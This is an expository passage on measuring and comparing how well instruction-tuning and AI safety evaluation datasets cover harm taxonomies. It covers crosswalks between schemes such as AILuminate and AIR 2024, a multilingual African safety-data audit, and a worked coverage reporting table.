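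These correlations rely heavily on artificial datasets. In the LLaMA experiment, 24 datasets each had between one and 5,000 distinct samples, repeated to make 10,000. A measure can score well by detecting repetition even if it can't rank realistic datasets. The next table therefore compares five methods that selected data from the same pool, plus one repeated dataset. Performance is a sum of standardised scores, so zero is average.

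| Selection method | LLaMA: effective clusters | LLaMA: performance | Qwen: effective clusters | Qwen: performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even sampling from clusters (K-means) | 907 | 1.32 | 929 | 1.06 |
| Random | 891 | 1.20 | 873 | 0.87 |
| Most representative samples (QDIT) | 873 | 1.25 | 855 | 1.23 |
| Minimum distance between samples (Repr Filter) | 699 | 1.05 | 385 | 1.35 |
| Farthest from samples already chosen (K-Center-Greedy) | 630 | 1.31 | 362 | 1.45 |
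| 100 samples repeated 100 times | 91 | −1.35 | 93 | −0.43 |

Without the repeated dataset, the rank correlation between entropy and performance is only 0.3 on LLaMA-3-8B and −0.9 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Five methods are too few for a firm conclusion, but a more even spread over clusters did not guarantee a better model. Yang and colleagues think this is because entropy ignores differences between samples in the same cluster. Another method, which chose the samples with the greatest total distance from all others, had only 92 effective clusters on LLaMA-3-8B and still performed well.

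Yang and colleagues calculated entropy only at K = 1,000, so their results don't show whether a finer or coarser division would predict performance better. For LLaMA-3-8B, they selected samples evenly from 100 clusters in one version and 1,000 in another, changing only granularity, but their results table averages the performance of the two versions.

Balancing the dataset across 100 clusters did not balance it across 1,000 finer ones. Measured by entropy over the 1,000 clusters, sampling evenly from all 1,000 gave 936 effective clusters, while sampling evenly from the 100 gave 879, slightly fewer than random selection gave.

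### Selection over a knowledge tree

TAGS, the selection method in *From Tags to Trees*, extends MIG's approach to a tree. Each sample adds information to its leaves and to every category above them. This information then spreads along the branches, and additional information counts for less at nodes that already have more. In a ten-level tree, the first sample in an untouched top category initially adds information to ten empty nodes, while the first sample in a leaf whose sibling already has samples adds information to only one. Selection therefore accounts for every level without a separate weight for each.

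Qwen3-8B trained on 5% of Tulu 3, selected this way, outperformed the same model trained on all of Tulu 3 by 5.84%. The gain was 2.23% on knowledge benchmarks and 12.34% on human-preference benchmarks. MIG's gain over the full pool works out at 3.2% on Llama3.1-8B and 3.6% on Qwen2.5-7B. The tree may not explain why MIG's gains are smaller, because the base models and taggers also differ.

The researchers also tested a version that matches the dataset to a target distribution over the leaves. It adds a penalty for the mismatch between the target share p_l of each leaf and the dataset's share a_l:

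```
mismatch = sum over leaves of  p_l × log(p_l / a_l)
```

This version raised average performance in the target domains by 4.24% compared with general selection over the same tree. This supports giving more weight to the topics a model will face, as mass coverage does. But users can take the target distribution from a benchmark, and part of any gain on that benchmark would then come from knowing its topics in advance.

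The mismatch also depends on granularity: splitting leaves can increase it but never reduce it. Suppose the target and the dataset are both half algebra and half geometry, so the mismatch is zero. If algebra is then split into linear equations and matrix decomposition, with target shares of 25% each and dataset shares of 45% and 5%, the mismatch rises to 0.26 (with natural logarithms). The dataset now needs more matrix decomposition problems, although it needed no changes at the broader level.

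Comparing levels of a tree like this would test granularity more cleanly than comparing separate tag lists. Researchers could select the same number of samples using one level at a time, keep the tags and quality scores the same, and measure coverage and performance at each level.

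## Comparing coverage figures from different taxonomies

Suppose one safety dataset covers 90% of its own taxonomy and another covers 60% of a different one. The first taxonomy lists ten kinds of financial crime, and its dataset has one prompt for each of nine. The second taxonomy lists 50 harms, and its dataset has ten prompts for each of 30, including financial crime.

On the list of 50 harms, the first dataset covers one category (2%), or none if a category needs ten prompts to count as covered. On the list of financial crimes, the second dataset covers anywhere from one category to all ten, because its ten prompts about financial crime might all concern the same type. The second dataset is broader on the list of harms but could be broader or narrower on the list of financial crimes, so comparing 90% with 60% doesn't show which dataset is broader.

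These lists differ in scope, number of categories and threshold. Categories with the same name can also have different boundaries. Onuoha and colleagues define hate speech to include attacks on people's political or communal identity. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the report on a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, excludes attacks based on political affiliation from its hate category. A dataset whose only hateful content attacks a party's supporters could cover hate under the first definition but not the second.

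Published figures differ just as widely. HarmBench covers 27% of the 45 categories in AIR 2024, but its own categories match all seven hazards in a comparison in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) still describes the field as fragmented across competing risk taxonomies.

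### What one level reveals about the next

Even within one taxonomy, coverage at one level is weak evidence of coverage at the next. Suppose we know only that a dataset covers c of K categories and that the K categories have L leaves in total.

```
lowest leaf coverage  = c / L
highest leaf coverage = (L − (K − c)) / L

with c = 23, K = 45 and L = 314:
lowest  =  23/314 =  7%
highest = 292/314 = 93%
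```

The low figure is correct if each covered category has only one covered leaf. The high figure is correct if each of the 22 empty categories has a single leaf and the dataset covers every other leaf.

Both limits assume that every category has at least one leaf. Otherwise the range would be 0% to 100%, because either the 23 covered categories or the 22 empty ones might have no leaves. The lower limit also assumes that every item in a category is assigned to one of its leaves and that the coverage threshold is one item. At higher thresholds the lower limit falls to zero, because splitting a covered category can leave too few items in each leaf.

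Knowing how the taxonomy branches lowers the upper end of the range. In AIR 2024, two discrimination categories contain 60 leaves, and adding two privacy categories brings the total to 132.

| What else is known | Lowest leaf coverage | Highest leaf coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 93% |
| The empty categories include discrimination | 7% | 75% |
| The empty categories include discrimination and privacy | 7% | 52% |
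| Every category has seven leaves (315 in total) | 7% | 51% |

The lower limit stays the same, because a category with 30 leaves still counts as covered if all its items are in one leaf. Raising the limit requires information about the items rather than the taxonomy.

These ranges are too wide to rank most pairs of datasets. A dataset that covers 32 of the 45 categories could cover between 10% and 96% of the leaves, and this range overlaps almost entirely with the one for 23 categories. Category coverage is no easier to infer from leaf coverage. A single category could have as many as 270 of the 314 leaves, so if a dataset covers 150 leaves, they could all belong to one category or be spread across all 45. Its category coverage could be anything from 2% to 100%.

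### Crosswalks and their errors

A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories of one scheme to those of another. It lets an auditor convert existing labels instead of relabelling every item. The accuracy of the converted labels depends on how closely the categories match.

| Kind of match | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | "Defamation" in two lists | The definitions differ |
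| Many-to-one | Elections and specialised advice become one category | Converting back credits both when only one has items |
| Overlapping | "Offensive" includes hate speech and harassment | The dataset gets credit for both but contains one |
| No match | Fraud, in a list of six harms without it | The items disappear from the count |

*AILuminate* has 12 hazard categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which describes a small safety classifier, groups them into seven classes so that each has enough training examples. To compare their classifier with the benchmark, the researchers expand each class back into its original hazards, a conversion they call "lossy but consistent".

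If we used that expansion to measure a dataset with items in all seven classes, we would count all 12 hazards as covered. The dataset might contain only seven (58%), one from each class. One class is also broader than the hazard it came from, because it adds harmful advice that the original leaves out. If all the dataset's items in that class are of the added kind, it might cover only six hazards (50%). Using the same expansion for two datasets doesn't solve this, because it can overstate one dataset's coverage more than the other's.

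When the auditor knows roughly how a label divides between the new categories, a probability is more informative than a yes or no. Let n_i be the number of items with label i in the old scheme, and M_ij the share of such items that belong in category j of the new one. If items are independent:

```
chance that the dataset covers category j
   = 1 − product over labels of  (1 − M_ij)^n_i
```

Suppose 1% of items labelled "offensive" are hate speech. A dataset with 200 items labelled "offensive" has an 87% chance of containing at least one example of hate speech, and a dataset with 20 has an 18% chance. A plain crosswalk would mark hate speech as covered in both.

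### The MLCommons comparison

Vidgen and colleagues compared their hazard list with 17 taxonomies from safety filters and research papers, mainly to see how similar they were. The comparison used only the seven hazards that the benchmark tested, out of 13 in their taxonomy.

| Hazards with a match, out of seven | Share | Taxonomies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 5 |
| 6 | 86% | 7 |
| 5 | 71% | 2 |
| 4 | 57% | 1 |
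| 3 | 43% | 1 |
| 2 | 29% | 1 |

These numbers come from the paper's comparison table. According to the paper's text, four taxonomies match all seven hazards, but the totals in the text add up to only 16.

A high score in this table can come from a single vague category. SafetyBench's "Illegal Activities" is matched to five of the seven hazards, including child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction. If an auditor used the table to convert SafetyBench labels into hazards, one prompt about shoplifting with that label would count as covering all five (71%). Vidgen and colleagues recognise that broad categories make results hard to interpret. They also accept some loose matches, such as HarmBench's "General Harm" for suicide and self-harm, so HarmBench's perfect score is partly due to generous matching.

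Some matches are hard to predict from the category names. The table matches "Sexual" in Google's PaLM 2 filter with sex-related crimes, but lists "Sexual" in Microsoft's Azure filter as having no counterpart. This difference may be right, because the researchers worked from each product's documentation. Counting the Azure category as a match would raise Azure's score from 43% to 57%.

The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because the MLCommons list has changed. Version 1.0 merges elections into specialised advice, which reduces the number of hazards from 13 to 12. A dataset with prompts for every hazard except elections would cover 92% of the 2024 list and 100% of version 1.0. Some boundaries between hazards also moved. The 2024 list puts non-sexual child abuse, except physical abuse, under non-violent crimes, while version 1.0 gives child abuse as an example of violent crime.

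Version 1.0 also lets users switch off two hazards, sexual content and specialised advice, when they don't apply to a product. A dataset that includes every hazard except these two covers 83% of the full list of 12 and 100% of the shortened one. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, version 1.1 still has 12 hazards and supports French as well as English. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported its release that February. A coverage figure should therefore come with the taxonomy version and a list of any categories left out.

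### Reconciling ten schemes in one audit

Onuoha and colleagues faced at least ten incompatible labelling schemes in their audit of Hausa, Swahili and French safety data. Some datasets had a single label for offensive text, while others had eight scores for toxicity or 12 categories of hazard. To map these to six harms, the researchers used three rules:

1. Map a label only if its published definition falls within the definition of the harm, whatever its name.
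2. If a label spans two harms, record it under both and flag the split.
3. If a label fits none of the six harms, record it as outside the framework.

They also kept each dataset's original labels, word for word, beside the mapping.

The second rule applied to a Hausa dataset whose "offensive" label mixes hate speech with harassment. The split doesn't affect the result for Hausa, because another native dataset labels the two separately. In a language whose only dataset had a mixed label like this, the split could make one of the two harms look covered when it isn't.

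Under the first rule, a small set of natively written Hausa prompts about violence against individuals does not count as extremism, because the audit defines extremism as ideological or communal violence. A wider definition would have raised Hausa's native coverage from two of six harms (33%) to three (50%) with no new data.

Another mapping relies on distinctions that annotators drew inconsistently (kappa = 0.13). The audit maps the three labels for Kenyan social media passages (derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous) to harassment, hate speech and extremism respectively. Swahili's partial native coverage of extremism depends on the "dangerous" label alone.

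The Swahili agent tasks on fraud and information leaks fell under the third rule. Onuoha and colleagues warn that a reader could wrongly take these tests as evidence that someone had evaluated Swahili for the other harms too. The choice of framework can also understate Swahili's coverage relative to French. Both languages have native data for four of the six harms, but if fraud were a seventh and French had no native data on it, Swahili would lead by 71% to 57%.

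The mapping is the researchers' own judgement. One person assessed each language slice, the team reviewed doubtful cases together, and no independent native speakers checked the mapping. Others can still check it using the definitions and original labels.

### The same tweets under different labels

Reused data makes these comparisons harder. Much of the material in later datasets came from three collections of Swahili and mixed-language tweets. AfriSenti labels tweets by sentiment, PolitiKweli labels political claims as fact or fake, and the third collection is about hate speech in Kenya. AfriHate took tweets from all three and labelled them as hate, abuse or neutral, and a separate dataset on political hate speech merged the same three.

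The same tweet can therefore count as misinformation in one dataset and harassment in another, while its sentiment label counts towards no harm category. All of these labels may be correct, but if an auditor pools the datasets, one collection of tweets can look like independent evidence for several categories.

An auditor should also remove duplicate texts before applying a threshold, or one tweet could count several times towards the minimum for a category.

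Onuoha and colleagues point out that the overlap is also a natural experiment that shows how much a judgement of harm depends on the scheme. An auditor could also use the overlap to improve crosswalks, by matching the duplicate tweets and counting how many with each label in one dataset have each label in another. This gives a direct estimate of M_ij. The estimate would apply best to similar tweets and would include the errors of both groups of annotators.

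### Lists that mix broad and narrow categories

Comparing two datasets at the same level of a taxonomy makes sense only if the categories at that level are about equally broad. Sas and Capiluppi (2022), in *Antipatterns in Software Classification Taxonomies*, use the term "mixed granularity" for lists that put general labels beside very specific ones, or a category beside its own subcategory without recording the relationship. They found this problem in several schemes for classifying software, including one that lists both "Cryptocurrency" and "Bitcoin".

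A single Bitcoin project, like a C++ request under InsTag's tags, can cover both categories if projects can have several labels, but only one if they can't. A crosswalk that merges the two categories can hide this difference, because coverage is then 100% either way.

Sas and Capiluppi suggest arranging the labels in a hierarchy. To measure how much the labels vary in breadth, they propose giving each one a rank, as biologists do with species and families, and counting how many ranks the list spans. In their case study, they grouped 69 categories of Java software into 13, which raised the size of the smallest category from one project to eight. If a category needs at least eight projects to count as covered, the 495 projects in the study cover all 13 broad categories. They cannot cover all 69 narrow ones, because those average only about seven projects each.

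Two related faults in taxonomies make crosswalks between them difficult. One is joining unrelated subjects in a single category, such as "Gaming and Chat Engines", which has no single counterpart in a list that separates them. The other is overusing a catch-all category. In one dataset of 10,000 projects, almost half were in "Others", and those projects can't be assigned to another scheme's categories unless someone reviews them again.

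### When two figures can be compared

To compare two datasets fairly, an auditor should have the same labeller apply one reference taxonomy to both, then count categories at the same level and threshold. If the datasets differ in size after removing duplicates, the auditor should rarefy the larger one to the size of the smaller one. If the summary combines levels or categories, it should use the same weights for both datasets.

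Labels must also describe the same thing, and the number of labels allowed per item must match. In *AILuminate*, each prompt belongs to one hazard, but a model's response to it can violate the rules for another hazard, or for several. The same dataset can therefore have different coverage when labelled by its prompts than when labelled by its responses.

The same labeller can have different error rates on different datasets. A language model might recognise self-harm more reliably in French than in Hausa, which would create more false gaps in the Hausa data. Detecting such a difference requires checking a sample from each dataset.

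Some rankings hold when the level changes. With a threshold of one, if dataset X covers every leaf that dataset Y covers and some others, X's coverage is at least as high as Y's at every broader level. This is true for any weights, because X covers every category that Y covers. It can fail at higher thresholds, because Y might have several leaves that each fall below the threshold but together bring their parent up to it. It can also fail on another taxonomy that divides the subject differently.

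When a crosswalk contains doubtful matches, the auditor can calculate coverage with only the exact matches, then with the doubtful ones included. If one dataset's lower figure is above the other's higher figure, the doubtful matches don't affect the ranking. Otherwise, someone needs to relabel the items in the disputed categories.

### Whose categories should be the reference?

Without a common public taxonomy, every developer can choose the list of categories that makes its own data look best. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* argues that results on an improvised taxonomy can't be compared with other systems' results. Ghosh and colleagues likewise want their taxonomy to give companies, researchers and regulators a common language.

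The objection to a common scheme is that it makes one group's categories the standard for everyone. Onuoha and colleagues found that the most widely used taxonomies in their audit came from English-language frameworks, and that translated datasets inherited them. Locally designed labels were uncommon. One native dataset distinguishes global harms from local ones, and an African hate-speech collection records whether an attack targets a communal or political group. Reducing that collection's labels to "hate speech" discards the information about targets. The audit's own six harms are open to the same objection, because they come from a professional association's framework.

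Keeping the original labels beside the mapping partly solves the problem. A reader who thinks violence against individuals belongs under extremism can find the affected Hausa prompts and recalculate coverage. But the original labels record only the distinctions that the dataset's builders made. If a translated dataset took its labels from the English original, they won't include a local category that nobody recorded. Most readers will also see only the headline percentage, which still uses the common scheme.

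An auditor can reduce this problem by measuring both datasets on both taxonomies. If the same dataset has higher coverage on both, the choice between those taxonomies doesn't explain the ranking. If the ranking changes, as it could in the opening example, the auditor should report both results and explain which categories cause the difference.

### A worked reporting table

An invented dataset has 520 prompts with one label each. Twenty of the prompts fit no hazard in version 1.0 of *AILuminate*, a taxonomy with three groups and 12 hazards. Ghosh and colleagues don't define a level below hazards for counting, but this example treats the subtypes named in their definitions as leaves. Hazards without subtypes count as one leaf each, which gives 33 leaves in total.

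| Group | Hazard | Prompts in each leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes | 48, 2 | 50 |
| Physical | Sex-related crimes | 4, 9, 12, 5, 0 | 30 |
| Physical | Child sexual exploitation | 12 | 12 |
| Physical | Suicide and self-harm | 21, 8, 1 | 30 |
| Physical | Indiscriminate weapons | 6, 3, 0, 1, 15 | 25 |
| Nonphysical | Intellectual property | 8 | 8 |
| Nonphysical | Defamation | 0 | 0 |
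| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes | 14, 62, 11, 38, 7, 58 | 190 |
| Nonphysical | Hate | 70 | 70 |
| Nonphysical | Privacy | 9, 13, 3 | 25 |
| Contextual | Specialised advice | 0, 12, 34, 4 | 50 |
| Contextual | Sexual content | 10 | 10 |

The auditor can use these counts to report coverage at each level and threshold. The last column shows the expected coverage, at a threshold of one, for 100 prompts drawn at random from the 500 that fit the taxonomy.

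| Level | Categories | At least 1 prompt | At least 5 | At least 10 | At least 50 | Random 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hazards | 12 | 92% | 92% | 83% | 33% | 89% |
| Leaves | 33 | 88% | 67% | 45% | 9% | 70% |

Alongside the table, the auditor should give the item coverage (96%), name the labeller and its measured error rates, and list the empty categories, which here are defamation and three leaves (bestiality, radiological weapons and electoral advice). Developers need this list to see what to add, because they can't tell from the percentages which categories are empty.

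The last column allows a comparison with a smaller dataset. Suppose another developer's 100 prompts all fit the taxonomy, are labelled in the same way, and cover 28 of the 33 leaves (85%). The larger dataset covers slightly more leaves in total (88%), but 100 of its prompts would cover only about 23 (70%), so the smaller dataset probably comes from a broader source.
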